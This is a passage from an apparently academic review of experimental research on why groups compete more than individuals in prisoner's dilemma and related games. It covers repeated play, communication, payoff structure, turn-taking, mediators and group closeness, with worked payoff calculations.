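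The prisoner's dilemma is a poor game for settling this dispute, because a clever selfish player and a player who wants to beat the other side both compete. In some auctions the two motives lead to different choices, because a bidder who is too eager to win pays more than the prize is worth. But Kugler and colleagues cite some experiments in which groups overbid more than individuals and others in which they overbid less, so auctions have not settled the dispute either.

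The evidence allows for both accounts. Discussion probably helps some groups notice that competing can earn them more, especially in simple games with known payoffs. But that doesn't explain why groups compete in Stag Hunt, or why the effect also appears in groups that never talked.

### Discussion can also make people cooperate

Discussion often has the opposite effect when the people talking are the ones whose interests conflict. Hopthrow and Abrams (2011), in *Decisions, Decisions*, had 270 psychology students play a prisoner's dilemma within groups of six. Each student chose individually and earned more by competing, whatever the other five did. For example, if one student competed while the rest cooperated, she received 400 points and the others 260 each.

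Before choosing, some groups spent five minutes writing down reasons without talking. Others discussed the game but were told not to reach a decision, and the rest discussed it and agreed on how everyone should choose. The final choices were anonymous, so nobody had to keep to the agreement. Students cooperated more after discussion than after writing, and most when they had also agreed on a decision. When they chose again 15 to 20 minutes later, away from their groups, only those who had made a group decision remained more cooperative.

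Only 46% of the students favoured cooperating at the start, yet 14 of the 15 groups that reached a decision chose to cooperate. If members' preferences were independent, a majority would have favoured cooperation in only about 4 of the 15 groups. Even if every evenly split group had also chosen to cooperate, the total would have been about 9. Cooperators must therefore have won over many of the others, which is the reverse of what happened in Morgan and Tindale's groups.

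If discussion only helped people see which choice paid each of them more, it should have made these students more competitive. A better explanation is that discussion favours whatever is best for the people taking part in it. Members of a single group do best together if they all cooperate. When they face another group, they earn more as a group by competing, and the people who would lose are not there to object.

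The quality of the argument matters too. Hopthrow and Hulbert (2005) found that fewer groups decided to cooperate when it was harder to demonstrate that cooperation was best for them. Perhaps a minority can persuade a group either to cooperate or to compete if it can show that its proposal serves the group. This would explain why a lone member who favors competing can sway her group when it faces another group. She might have less success if the benefits of competing were less obvious.

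### Talk, shared earnings or a binding decision?

Members of a laboratory group usually talk with each other, share the results, and make one binding choice by vote or consensus. Researchers have tried to find out which of these differences between groups and individuals produces the effect.

Wildschut, Lodewijkx and Insko, a team that included researchers from both camps, tested the effect of a binding decision in *Toward a reconciliation of diverging perspectives on interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (2001). Dutch and American students played three rounds of a prisoner's dilemma as individuals, as members of groups bound by a joint choice, or as members of groups not bound by one. They all played against a programmed opponent, so tougher opponents could not explain any extra competition by groups.

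Members bound by a joint choice competed more than the other participants. Unbound members did not differ significantly from individuals, and the two nationalities did not differ significantly from each other. Wildschut and his colleagues proposed that this result reconciles the two perspectives. Laboratories could therefore reach different conclusions about whether groups are competitive simply because only some of them require a joint choice.

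A binding decision could increase competition in at least two ways. First, it hides each member's preference from the other side, which Kugler and colleagues call a "shield of anonymity". The second way follows from Morgan and Tindale's percentages. When members choose separately, one can compete while her teammates cooperate, but when the choice is joint and she wins the argument, they all compete. The two explanations make different predictions about a group that must publish its members' votes, because publication would remove the anonymity but a persuasive competitor could still commit everyone to competing.

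Sharing the results also affects how much people compete. *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports an experiment in which three people, the targets, faced three observers who sat in separate rooms. The researchers varied whether the targets shared a common fate, and both sides competed more when the targets shared one. The observers' own situation was the same either way, so they must have been reacting to the people they faced.

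Statistical analyses of the two experiments in that study suggested that seeing a set of people as a unit may increase greed within the set and fear in those facing it. People whose outcomes depended on each other saw themselves more as a unit, and this went with more greed. The people facing them also saw them more as a unit, and this went with more fear. These analyses rest on correlations between ratings, so they can't establish that seeing people as a unit caused the greed or fear.

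The next table compares how four groups of participants made their choices, with the gap in competition between each and the corresponding individuals.

| Experiment | Talk within the group before choosing | Members' earnings tied together | Joint choice | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildschut and colleagues, private choices | No | Yes | No | 9 (not significant) |
| Wildschut and colleagues, accountable choices | No, but expected afterwards | Yes | No | 36 |
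| Power experiment, equal power | No | Yes | Majority vote announced | 26 |
| Gong and colleagues, certain payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | 48 |

The gap is largest where all three features are present, but the experiments also differed in payoffs and number of rounds, so the difference between two rows does not measure the effect of a single feature. The accountable students are the most informative case, because their 36-point gap means that a gap can occur without a binding decision when members share their earnings and expect to answer to each other.

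A binding decision may also make groups more competitive without discussion. In the power experiment, when power was equal and a majority vote was merely announced, groups competed substantially more than individuals. In the 2007 experiment on acting as a group, three people competed more when a vote bound them than when they chose separately. But Cooper and Kagel's deciders, who chose for a silent partner, behaved much like individuals, perhaps because nobody could argue with them, encourage them to compete or outvote them.

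## Do groups stay more competitive when play is repeated?

When two sides play only one round, neither can respond to the other's choice. If they will meet again, each can reward the other for cooperating and punish it for competing, so even a purely selfish side may earn more by cooperating. In two experiments by economists, groups began less cooperative than individuals but became more cooperative than them after facing a few opponents.

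### How future rounds can make cooperation pay

Economists call a series of rounds against the same opponent a *supergame*, and each new supergame brings a new opponent. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, Kagel and McGee (2016) fixed every supergame at ten rounds. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2023) set the length at random. This paper is the published version of the study with silent partners. Both experiments used the same payoffs, in units that participants later exchanged for dollars.

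| | B cooperates | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A earns 105 (R), B earns 105 (R) | A earns 5 (S), B earns 175 (T) |
| **A competes** | A earns 175 (T), B earns 5 (S) | A earns 75 (P), B earns 75 (P) |

In each round, a side earns 70 units more by competing, whatever the other side does. Rapoport's cooperation index is 0.18 (30/170), compared with 0.33 for the matrix of 80, 60, 40 and 20, so these payoffs are less favourable to cooperation.

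Now suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another, as in Cooper and Kagel's experiment, so a supergame lasts ten rounds on average. One simple plan is to compete in every round. Another, known as Grim Trigger, is to cooperate until the opponent competes and then compete for the rest of the supergame. The table shows what a side can expect to earn over a whole supergame.

| Own plan | Other side plays Grim Trigger | Other side always competes |
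|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger | 10 × 105 = 1,050 | 5 + 9 × 75 = 680 |
| Always compete | 175 + 9 × 75 = 850 | 10 × 75 = 750 |

Against an opponent that plays Grim Trigger, a side earns 200 units more by also playing Grim Trigger than by always competing. Against an opponent that always competes, it earns 70 units less with Grim Trigger. If *q* is the probability that the opponent plays Grim Trigger, then Grim Trigger earns more on average when 200*q* is greater than 70(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 26%. In a single round, competing earns more however likely the opponent is to cooperate.

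Another round also has to be likely enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A side that exploits a Grim Trigger opponent gains 70 units once, then earns 75 instead of 105 in each later round, a loss of 30. With these payoffs, the later losses offset the gain only if the chance of another round is at least 70%.

A known last round weakens the argument for cooperating. If a game ends after round ten, nobody can punish a side for what it does in that round, so selfish players will compete then. If both sides foresee this, cooperating in round nine can't win cooperation in round ten, so they will compete in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Perfectly selfish and rational players who know this about each other would therefore never cooperate. Real players often do, because each hopes the other will keep cooperating for a while.

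Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since always competing is still the best reply to an opponent that always competes. Frightened groups might therefore go on competing, while selfish groups that trust their opponent should cooperate. If groups make better self-interested decisions than individuals, as Charness and Sutter conclude, they should compete more in a single round but may compete less when competing now would put later cooperation at risk.

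### The psychologists' own tests

Psychologists had already found that groups respond to the prospect of future rounds. In 1998, Insko and colleagues found a smaller gap between groups and individuals when opponents reciprocated, and the 2003 meta-analysis later found the same across experiments. But a real group, unlike an opponent instructed to reciprocate, may start by competing and wait for the other side to cooperate first.

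In the 2001 experiment, groups cooperated much more when they expected to meet again. If opponents chose independently, the share of pairings in which both sides cooperate would rise from about 19% to 52%. All the groups played only one round, so the expectation alone changed their behaviour. The experiment did not test whether they would have kept cooperating, or how they would have treated a second opponent.

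### Ten rounds and a known ending

Kagel and McGee compared 51 two-person teams with 52 individuals. Teams played only teams, and individuals played only individuals. Teammates discussed each choice by typing messages, but they could not message their opponents.

In the first round of the first supergame, both sides cooperated in 12% of pairings between teams and 46% of pairings between individuals. Mutual cooperation requires two cooperators, so these figures imply that about 35% of teams and 68% of individuals cooperated, a gap of roughly 33 points that is similar to the gaps in psychologists' experiments.

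The gap soon reversed, with teams cooperating about as often as individuals in the second supergame and more often after that. By the last supergame in the comparison, both sides cooperated in the first round in 52% of pairings between teams and 38.5% of pairings between individuals. The teams' rate had risen by 40 percentage points, while the individuals' rate had fallen by about 8.

Teams changed even though they had less to gain from cooperating. According to Cooper and Kagel's later analysis of the data, an individual who cooperated in the first round of an early supergame could expect to earn 92 units more over that supergame than one who competed. For a team, the difference was only 22 units, because its opponents were less cooperative.

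The teams' messages help explain why cooperation started slowly. Of 24 teams that competed in their first round, 22 did so mainly because it was safe. Of 17 that cooperated, 12 hoped to achieve mutual cooperation and its higher payoff. Later, teams talked about how much more they could earn if both sides cooperated, and expected their opponents to have noticed this too. They planned to cooperate but expected cooperation to break down near the end.

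In the last round, teams were again more competitive than individuals. Only 9.8% of teams ever cooperated in a last round, compared with 26.9% of individuals. A last round is strategically much like a single encounter, since nothing in it can affect a later round with the same opponent. The experienced teams seem to have cooperated because it was profitable, while more of the individuals seem to have had another reason, such as a sense of fairness, a reluctance to betray a partner, or a failure to notice that the round was the last.

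### When any round might be the last

Cooper and Kagel compared 58 two-person teams with 104 individuals, again at Ohio State University. After each round, there was a 90% chance of playing another round against the same opponent. They used the same random sequences for matched sessions of teams and individuals, so the series of rounds against each opponent were equally long in both conditions. Each team member received the team's full payoff.

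Teams had about two minutes to discuss each of the first two rounds of a supergame and 40 seconds for each later round. They agreed on a choice more than 99% of the time. The table compares the results with those from the ten-round games, using the percentage of pairings in which both sides cooperated in the first round.

| Length of supergame | When | Individuals | Teams | Teams minus individuals |
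|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds | First supergame | 46.2% | 12.0% | −34 points |
| Ten rounds | Last supergame compared | 38.5% | 52.0% | +14 points |
| 90% chance of another round | First supergame | 19.2% | 10.3% | −9 points |
| 90% chance of another round | Last supergame compared | 36.5% | 55.2% | +19 points |

Teams behaved almost identically in the two experiments. The initial gap was much smaller in the second because individuals cooperated much less. This happened even though the payoffs, procedures and student population were the same and the uncertain ending should have favoured cooperation. The size of the initial gap evidently depends heavily on how much individuals happen to cooperate at the start.

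The 9-point gap is also weak evidence by itself, because it comes from 3 of 29 pairings between teams and 10 of 52 between individuals and could easily be due to chance. The later improvement by teams is better established. Mutual cooperation in the first round rose in all six team sessions (p = .028, the lowest this test can give with six sessions), while the change among individuals was not significant. The difference between the two increases had p = .075 in a direct comparison but was significant at the 5% level in regressions that accounted for experience and supergame length.

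#### What the teams were thinking

In the first supergame, 55% of teams planned to compete throughout. The reason they gave most often in the first round was distrust of the other team (42% of cases). About 20% thought only of the immediate payoff. These reasons come from messages teammates wrote to each other while they were still deciding. Individuals had nobody to write to, so we can't tell from the messages whether teams were more distrustful than individuals.

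Fear matters more in repeated play than in single encounters with known payoffs, where the evidence favours greed as the explanation. One reason is that in a long repeated game, a selfish side does best by cooperating if it trusts its opponent to play Grim Trigger, which means cooperating until the other side competes and then competing in every later round. A side that competes from the start is therefore either distrustful or not thinking ahead. The teams mentioned both reasons.

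Teams that talked about the benefits of mutual cooperation were more likely to cooperate in the first round, and those that expressed distrust were less likely to. Talking about how a choice would affect later rounds made no clear difference. A team could see that competing would hurt future cooperation and still decide that it couldn't risk earning only 5 units.

Combining two people's insight doesn't explain these first choices either. Judging by the rates of mutual cooperation, about 44% of individuals cooperated in their first round. If a team cooperated whenever at least one member would have done so alone, about 69% of teams should have cooperated, but only about a third did. Cooper and Kagel made this comparison more carefully and found that teams started below the predicted rate and later only just reached the lower end of its margin of error.

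Many teams changed their minds after long conversations that continued over several rounds, sometimes into the next supergame. Once a team realised that both sides could earn more, it still had to get the other team to cooperate without being able to speak to it. One participant wrote, "if we could just send them like one sentence we'd have it made".

Teams that switched to cooperation on their own initiative most often did so to lead by example. They cooperated for a few rounds, accepted the losses and hoped that the other side understood. Coders found this reasoning in 53% of these cases. In another 24%, teams cooperated to find out what sort of opponent they had.

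Leading by example was a sensible risk. A team that switches from competing to cooperating while the other side competes gives up 70 units in that round. If the other side then follows, the team earns 30 units more in each later round, or 270 over the average of nine remaining rounds. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 26%, the same threshold as before. Teams that cooperated in the first round did earn more, averaging 91 units a round compared with 83 for teams that competed.

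The conversations also show that teams usually planned only the first few rounds and improvised when something unexpected happened. Their repeated attempts to start cooperation could look like deliberate reciprocity. A common statistical method, which infers strategies from choices alone, suggests that by the fifth to seventh supergames 66% of teams were using some version of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last choice. Coders who read the messages put the figure at 16% and assigned 51% to versions of Grim Trigger.

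In about 6% of supergames, teams also planned to cooperate for a while and then compete at around the tenth round, because they wrongly thought the supergame was due to finish. The chance of another round was always 90%. As in the ten-round games, these teams turned competitive when they thought they had little left to lose.

### Slower to change, but less likely to go back

Cooper and Kagel describe teams as learning to cooperate faster, and teams' overall rate of cooperation did rise faster. But teams weren't quicker to try cooperating. Between one supergame and the next, 25% of individuals who had opened by competing switched to cooperating, compared with 19% of teams. The difference was larger among those who had opened by cooperating, where 20% of individuals went back to competing, compared with 9% of teams.

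These switching rates are enough to produce the reversal. If they stayed constant, the share of sides that opened by cooperating would level off when equal numbers switched each way, at about 68% for teams (19/(19 + 9)) and about 56% for individuals (25/(25 + 20)). If teams started at 32% and individuals at 44%, as the first supergame implies, teams would overtake individuals in the fourth.

The teams' plans also shifted mostly toward cooperation. Of the 32 teams that planned to compete throughout their first supergame, 20 had a potentially cooperative plan in their last. Only 3 of the 26 teams that began with a potentially cooperative plan planned to compete throughout their last supergame. But ten teams planned to compete throughout every supergame they played.

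Teams were also steadier within supergames. Among pairs that began with mutual cooperation, 8.9% of individuals had moved to a different outcome by the second round and 16.0% by the third, compared with 0% and 1.4% of teams.

Teams' steadiness makes them less likely than individuals to stop competing once both sides have started. After a round of mutual competition, pairs of individuals had a 5.0% chance of moving to another outcome in the next round, and pairs of teams had a 1.7% chance. If those chances stayed the same, two individuals would remain in mutual competition for all of the next nine rounds about 63% of the time, and two teams about 86%.

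The messages may explain why teams changed course so rarely. Teammates who discussed only a change made it 54% of the time, but those who also discussed staying as they were changed only 13% of the time. Cooper and Kagel treat the second kind of conversation as a disagreement, although in some cases the two people may have been weighing the options together. Either way, a team could act only when both members entered the same choice, so each could hold up a change.

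Teammates may also have misread each other. Cooper and Kagel refer to pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt a practice but assume everyone else accepts it. The accountable students in Southampton may have made a similar mistake in thinking most of their teammates wanted them to compete. In repeated play, however, the same tendency can protect cooperation once a team has adopted it.

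#### Responsibility without discussion

A team member might choose more carefully just because the choice affects two people. Cooper and Kagel tested this by pairing individual decision makers with silent partners who earned the same amount as they did. The table compares the three conditions in the four sets of sessions that included all of them.

| | Individuals | Deciders with a silent partner | Teams |
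|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation, first round of first supergame | 26% | 25% | 16% |
| Mutual cooperation, first round of last supergame compared | 44% | 56% | 68% |
| Average changes of outcome per supergame | 1.29 | 1.89 | 0.87 |

None of the differences between individuals and deciders was significant, but the evidence that discussion and joint decisions explain how teams played is stronger for some behaviors than for others. Deciders changed course more often than individuals, if anything, so responsibility for a partner can't explain why teams were steady. It also didn't make deciders more cautious at the start. But their final rate of cooperation was halfway between the rates for individuals and teams, and with only four sessions in this condition, responsibility may have had a moderate effect that the experiment could not detect.

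### When choices sometimes go wrong

In both of these experiments, each side's choice always took effect as intended. In *Individual versus group choices of repeated game strategies*, Cason and Mui (2019) studied games in which chance could reverse a side's choice. A side that suffers a loss in such a game can't be sure the other side intended it, and under Grim Trigger a single accident would end cooperation for good.

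Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found that successful individuals dealt with such mistakes in two ways. *Lenient* players don't retaliate the first time the other side competes, which avoids some conflicts. *Forgiving* players may retaliate, but then try to return to cooperation, which limits how long conflicts last.

Cason and Mui had individuals and three-person groups choose strategies from a long list. Groups used forgiving and tit-for-tat strategies more than individuals did, but always competing was the most popular strategy for both. Overall, groups and individuals cooperated at similar rates.

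In the Amsterdam experiment with accidental errors, by contrast, students who represented a team reacted more harshly than individuals to disappointing donations. The procedures may explain the difference. The Amsterdam representatives acted alone and responded round by round, when a small gift could feel like a betrayal. Cason and Mui's groups could discuss how to handle mistakes and mostly chose a rule in advance. A group that plans for accidents may be more forgiving than a representative who has just suffered one, but nobody has run an experiment that varies only whether groups plan ahead.

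In a comparison condition without such errors, both groups and individuals cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Cooper and Kagel point out that the payoffs and the chance of another round strongly favoured cooperation there. Cooperating was worthwhile if a side saw at least about a 5% chance that its opponent would play Grim Trigger, compared with 26% by the same calculation in Cooper and Kagel's own game. Even fairly suspicious groups therefore had good reason to cooperate, which left little room for a difference between groups and individuals.

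### Does the effect belong to first encounters?

The economists' results suggest a way to reconcile the two literatures. Cooper and Kagel note that psychologists typically run a single supergame, so they see only how groups treat their first opponent. On this view, the discontinuity effect is real but disappears as groups gain experience.

Participants in the psychologists' experiments often played several rounds against the same opponent, but more such rounds would not necessarily have closed the gap. In Cooper and Kagel's experiment, cooperation changed little after the first few rounds of a supergame. Teams that had fallen into mutual competition seldom escaped from it. The large changes came between supergames, when a new opponent let teams start again and apply what they had learned.

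In the last rounds of the ten-round games, however, experienced teams were less willing than individuals to cooperate when they had nothing left to gain from it. With experience, teams seem to learn when cooperation benefits them, but they don't seem to become more reluctant to exploit an opponent. A team that had learned to cooperate in long supergames might well compete if it knew it would meet its next opponent only once.

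Gong and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea. Their participants also faced several opponents, yet the gap was still 48 points when payoffs were certain. That is an overall figure, so the gap may have narrowed with time, but one this large would be very surprising if groups had overtaken individuals after one or two supergames, as Kagel and McGee's teams did. Experience with several opponents is apparently not always enough to close the gap.

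Group size could explain the difference. Gong and colleagues used groups of three, which could decide by majority vote, while Kagel and McGee used teams of two. In a pair, either member can block a change, which helped keep the teams cooperative. In a group of three, two members can outvote a third who wants to keep cooperating. Size alone doesn't prevent cooperation, however, since Cason and Mui's groups also had three members and cooperated about as much as individuals.

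*How teammates communicate* could also matter. The Ohio State teams typed their messages and were told not to identify themselves. Anonymous members have less reason to worry about looking disloyal, and students in Southampton competed more when they were accountable to their in-group. The Ohio State teammates still read each other's messages, but they did not have to face each other afterwards.

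Contact between the two sides probably affects how cooperative individuals are at the start. In the cubicle experiment, where opponents talked for a minute, only 17% of individuals competed when choices were private. In Cooper and Kagel's experiment, where opponents had no contact, about 56% competed in the first round. Psychologists may find large gaps partly because a short conversation makes individuals so cooperative. In economists' experiments, teams may find it easier to overtake individuals in cooperation because individuals start out distrustful. But contact doesn't always leave groups less cooperative than individuals. In *Cooperation through communication* (Kagel, 2018), opponents talked freely before ten-round games of this kind, and 95% to 100% of both teams and individuals cooperated in the first round.

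The payoffs also differ. By Rapoport's index, the Ohio State matrix was less favourable to cooperation than the one in the Southampton power experiment, but the long supergames offset this by giving each side more to lose if cooperation broke down. Comparing the matrices without accounting for the expected number of rounds would therefore be misleading.

No experiment has varied all these features separately, so we can't attribute all of the difference between the literatures to inexperience. Inexperience is still a good explanation of the change within the Ohio State experiments, because the same teams, with the same payoffs and rules, behaved differently after a few opponents. The firmest conclusion is that a gap measured in a first encounter is a poor guide to how experienced groups will behave, at least when they will interact for a long time and can recognise that cooperating is profitable.

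## What else brings competition between groups down?

Repeated play gives groups a selfish reason to cooperate, but many groups meet only once or can't count on meeting again. Researchers have also tried letting the two sides talk, changing the payoffs or the order of moves, bringing in an outsider, and changing how people see the two groups. Reassurance may be enough for a group that competes out of fear, but a group that competes out of greed needs a reason to expect that it won't gain by exploiting the other side.

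### Talking to the other side

The 2003 meta-analysis found larger gaps between groups and individuals when participants could communicate freely. Insko, Schopler and colleagues had already studied why in *The Role of Communication in Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* (1993). They had groups and individuals play the game with a safe way out, and allowed only some of them to communicate with their opponents.

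If people expect groups to be untrustworthy, they should also doubt a group's promises. Insko and colleagues therefore predicted that communication would increase cooperation more between individuals than between groups, and it did.

Insko and colleagues also wanted to know what people would do instead of cooperating when they couldn't talk. They expected individuals to choose the safe option more often than groups, because an individual has no teammates to encourage exploitation. The results confirmed this too, and the researchers took it as evidence of greed in groups.

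But the second result may partly follow from the first. Suppose silence lowers cooperation by 40 percentage points among individuals and by 15 among groups, and in both cases half of those who stop cooperating withdraw and half compete. Withdrawal then rises by 20 points among individuals and 7.5 among groups, even though the split between withdrawing and competing is the same. Evidence of greed would have to come from a difference in that split between individuals and groups.

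Kagel found no such disadvantage for groups in his ten-round games with free talk between opponents. If his first-round cooperation rates of 95% to 100% held from the start, cooperation was at least 60 percentage points higher among teams, and 27 points higher among individuals, than in Kagel and McGee's similar games without talk. The larger difference among teams is the reverse of what Insko and colleagues found, though it comes from comparing two separate experiments.

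The results may differ because conversation has to create more trust in some games than in others. In the earlier example of a single-round game with a safe option, a group that refuses to exploit anyone will cooperate only if it thinks the other side is more than 75% likely to cooperate. Cooperating in a ten-round game without a safe option takes much less trust. Suppose, with Kagel and McGee's payoffs, that a team faces an opponent that plays Grim Trigger, cooperates for nine rounds, and then competes in the tenth.

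- The team earns 9 × 105 + 175 = 1,120 units, compared with 850 for competing throughout, a gain of 270.
- If the opponent competes throughout instead, the team loses 70 units by cooperating in the first round.
- Cooperating at the start is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting a Grim Trigger opponent is above 70/340, or about 21%.

A group that only half believes a promise would refuse to cooperate in the first game but agree to in the second. The same distrust of groups in both experiments could therefore produce a gap in only one.

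A long game also makes promises easier to believe, because a side that breaks its word in round one gives up the later gains. The conversations in Kagel's experiment fit this explanation. Opponents mostly discussed how much more they could earn by cooperating and said little about punishing anyone who didn't. They seem to have used the conversations to agree on a plan that already suited both sides. When almost everyone cooperates, teams and individuals can't differ much in how often they do so.

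Kagel's figures are for the first round, and some pairs ran into trouble afterwards. Restoring cooperation after an early betrayal typically required compensating the injured side. One way is to let the injured side compete for a round while the other cooperates. With the Ohio State payoffs, each side would then earn 5 units in one round and 175 in the other. That total of 180 is 30 less than each would have earned from two rounds of mutual cooperation (210). An apology alone would leave the injured side 170 units behind, which a group that cares about relative gain may find hard to accept.

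Talks between groups can also worsen their relations if the negotiators are competitive, as the title of *Competitive representative negotiations worsen intergroup relations* (2014) indicates. The paper examines how the conduct of two negotiators affects relations between the groups they represent, whatever agreement they reach. This is a particular risk for groups that send representatives, because representatives tend to assume that their own side wants them to be tough.

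### Talking when only one motive is at work

Bornstein and Gilula had groups play an assurance game, where fear is the only reason to compete, and every group reached peace after meeting the other side. In a team version of Chicken, where greed is the only reason, members still contributed to the fight 78% of the time after the same sequence of discussions.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effects of Within-Group Communication on Group Decision and Individual Choice*, Bornstein, Mingelgrin and Rutte (1996) had three-person teams play both games without meeting the other team. They played with or without a discussion inside each team. The vast majority of teams competed in both games, though their discussions showed different reasons in each. Talking with the other side therefore seems to have ended the competition in one game but left most of it in the other.

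A believable promise of peace removes the only reason to fight in the assurance game, but in Chicken, a greedy group that believes the promise can expect to win by fighting. A group can also use the meeting to threaten, because an opponent that believes the threat does best to give way.

Talk seems to fail against greed when players lose nothing by breaking a promise. Bornstein and Gilula conclude that communication is useless when greed drives the conflict, but that is too strong as a general rule. They studied only two games, and Kagel's opponents cooperated because more rounds would follow, even though they had a selfish reason to compete in any single round.

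### Making mutual competition ruinous

Changing the payoffs might restrain greed even if talk can't remove it. Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996), in *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, give war and strikes as examples of conflicts that end in disaster for both sides if neither gives way. When Wolf and colleagues made the disaster in Chicken worse, groups no longer competed more than individuals.

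They link this result to the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which holds that two nuclear powers will not attack each other if an attack would destroy both. For example, suppose that T is 80 credits, R is 60 and S is 40, and that mutual competition pays either 20 or −100.

| | Mutual competition pays 20 | Mutual competition pays −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from competing if the other side cooperates | 20 | 20 |
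| Loss from competing if the other side competes | 20 | 140 |
| Chance of the other side cooperating that makes competing worthwhile | above 50% | above 87.5% |

The temptation to compete is the same in both games, but giving in to it is much riskier in the harsher game. A side that wants to come out ahead has a reason to compete against a competitor anyway, because cooperating would leave it 40 credits behind, while competing would produce a tie. If a group would give up more than half a credit to improve its relative position by one credit, it will always compete in the milder game. In the harsher game, it would have to be willing to give up more than 3.5 credits. This higher threshold could be why the gap disappeared in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

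The experiment shows that groups became no more competitive than individuals, not that they stopped competing. Even rare competition matters when it is ruinous. Suppose each side in the example competes just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its two choices. Each then competes 50% of the time in the milder game and 12.5% of the time in the harsher one, so both compete at once in 25% of rounds in the milder game and about 1.6% in the harsher one. Average earnings are higher in the harsher game (57.5 credits against 50), but over 50 rounds the chance that both sides compete at least once, with disastrous results, is about 54%. The higher average would matter little if one such disaster ended the series for good.

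The remedy also depends on both sides knowing the payoffs, which participants could read from a table. A group that underestimates the damage, or thinks the other side will always give way, is in effect playing the milder game.

### Taking turns to choose

A less dangerous change is to let one side see the other's choice before making its own. Insko and his colleagues tested this in a 1998 experiment that Cohen and Insko summarise. In one condition, one group learned its opponent's choice before making its own in the first round, and the groups swapped roles in the second. In the other condition, both groups chose at the same time.

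Groups cooperated 76% of the time when they took turns and 45% of the time when they chose simultaneously. Cooperation rose both in groups that chose first at the start and in those that chose second. If the first group cooperated, the second always did too.

Taking turns reduces both fear and greed. The group that chooses second already knows what the other group chose, so it has nothing to fear if that group cooperated. The group that chooses first can't expect to exploit the other if it thinks the other will copy its choice. In the matrix of 80, 60, 40 and 20 credits, a first mover whose opponent copies it earns 60 by cooperating and 40 by competing, and can't earn 80.

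Turn-taking still lets the second mover take 80 credits from a first mover that cooperates. In Insko's experiment, the second mover knew it would go first in the next round, when the other group could take revenge. Without a next round, a selfish second mover would compete, and a first mover that foresaw this would compete too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that turn-taking would reduce competition in a single encounter.

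In the same 1998 article, groups cooperated 92% of the time over 15 rounds against an opponent that began by cooperating and then copied their last choice, compared with 72% against ordinary opponents. The copying opponents were confederates of the experimenters, so they always cooperated first. Cohen and Insko warn that two sides that copy each other can just as easily get stuck returning hostility. For such cases they suggest forgiveness, citing experiments by Paul Van Lange and colleagues in which generosity and apologies limited the harm from misunderstandings between individuals.

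### Bringing in a third party

An outsider could reassure frightened groups by carrying messages they wouldn't believe from each other, and could restrain greedy ones by imposing a settlement. Both depend on the outsider being fair. Loschelder, Bündgens and Trötschel (2012) studied this in mediation-arbitration, a procedure in which a third party first helps the two sides try to agree and then decides the matter if they can't.

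In two studies, third parties who belonged to the same group as one disputant favoured that side when they arbitrated. Those with no connection to either side imposed balanced settlements, and in the second study, so did those connected to both. The favouritism depended on how much control the third party had over the decision, which differs between mediation and arbitration. A biased third party may therefore seem acceptable as a mediator but favour one side once given the power to decide.

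The finding about double ties is useful because people with no connection to either side of a dispute may know little about it and can be hard to find. A theoretical paper, *Identity, bargaining, and third-party mediation* (2011), suggests another advantage of such ties. It proposes that people have several identities and that negotiation can change which one matters most. Mediators should then be more effective when they strengthen an identity that the disputants share, and someone who belongs to both sides seems well placed to do that.

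These studies are more informative about third parties than about groups. Loschelder and colleagues measured whether settlements were balanced. Testing whether third parties reduce the discontinuity effect would require comparing groups with individuals, both with and without a third party.

### Does closeness within a group make matters worse?

Members of a close group might support each other's selfish choices, and outsiders might find such a group more threatening. The psychologist Donald Campbell coined *entitativity* in 1958 for the degree to which a set of people seems to be a single unit. He took the cues for judging this from Max Wertheimer's 1923 work on how people group separate shapes. Things look like a unit if they move together, lie close together or resemble one another.

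*Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* tested all three cues, and only common fate consistently increased competition. So closeness seems to increase competition when members win or lose together, while sitting together or having things in common may have little effect. But the experimenters' versions of proximity and similarity could also have been too weak to show a consistent effect.

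The result suggests that paying members separately would make groups less competitive. That is easy in a laboratory, but most real groups exist because their members share something. It may be more practical to extend common fate to the other side. In the matrix of 80, 60, 40 and 20 credits, competing adds 20 credits to a side's own earnings and takes 40 from the other's. If each side had to give the other a fraction *s* of its credits, competing would change a side's total by 20(1 − *s*) − 40*s*, or 20 − 60*s*. Competing would therefore lower a side's total if *s* were more than a third.

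A group that mainly wanted to beat the other side would still have a reason to compete. When each side hands over a third, competing improves the group's relative position by 20 credits, down from 60 without sharing. Each side would have to hand over half to eliminate this advantage.

#### Shared goals or a shared identity?

Montoya and Pinter (2016), in *A Model for Understanding Positive Intergroup Relations Using the In-Group-Favoring Norm*, also think common interests are the more promising approach. In their view, the norm of putting one's own group first requires members to do what serves the group, which may be to cooperate. They therefore recommend giving the two groups goals they can reach only together, which they consider more direct than persuading members that they all belong to one larger group.

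In a 1984 experiment by Ben-Yoav and Pruitt, having to answer to their groups made representatives more cooperative when cooperation seemed good for the group and less cooperative when it did not. In a 2013 experiment, Montoya and Pittinsky told participants that their group's norm was either to cooperate or to compete with another group. Those most committed to putting their group first competed more under the competitive norm. Under the cooperative norm they were only "descriptively" more cooperative, so the evidence so far links loyalty more reliably to competition than to cooperation.

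Evidence on shared identity is mixed. In *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization*, sharing a category with the other side made groups both compete and cooperate more often. In the paper's other experiment, making the opponent seem more trustworthy did not significantly change competition, so neither approach seems to have made groups less willing to exploit their opponents.

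Koch, Dorrough and colleagues (2020), in *The ABC of society*, found that similarity between the two sides goes with cooperation. They recruited 583 people from 30 social groups in the United States, such as Democrats, Muslims and the upper class. Each played a one-round game with one member of every group, knowing only which group that person came from. People cooperated more with groups they saw as similar to their own in socioeconomic success and in how conservative or progressive their beliefs were. But each participant chose alone, with no teammates to please or share the blame with. This perceived similarity is also hard to change.

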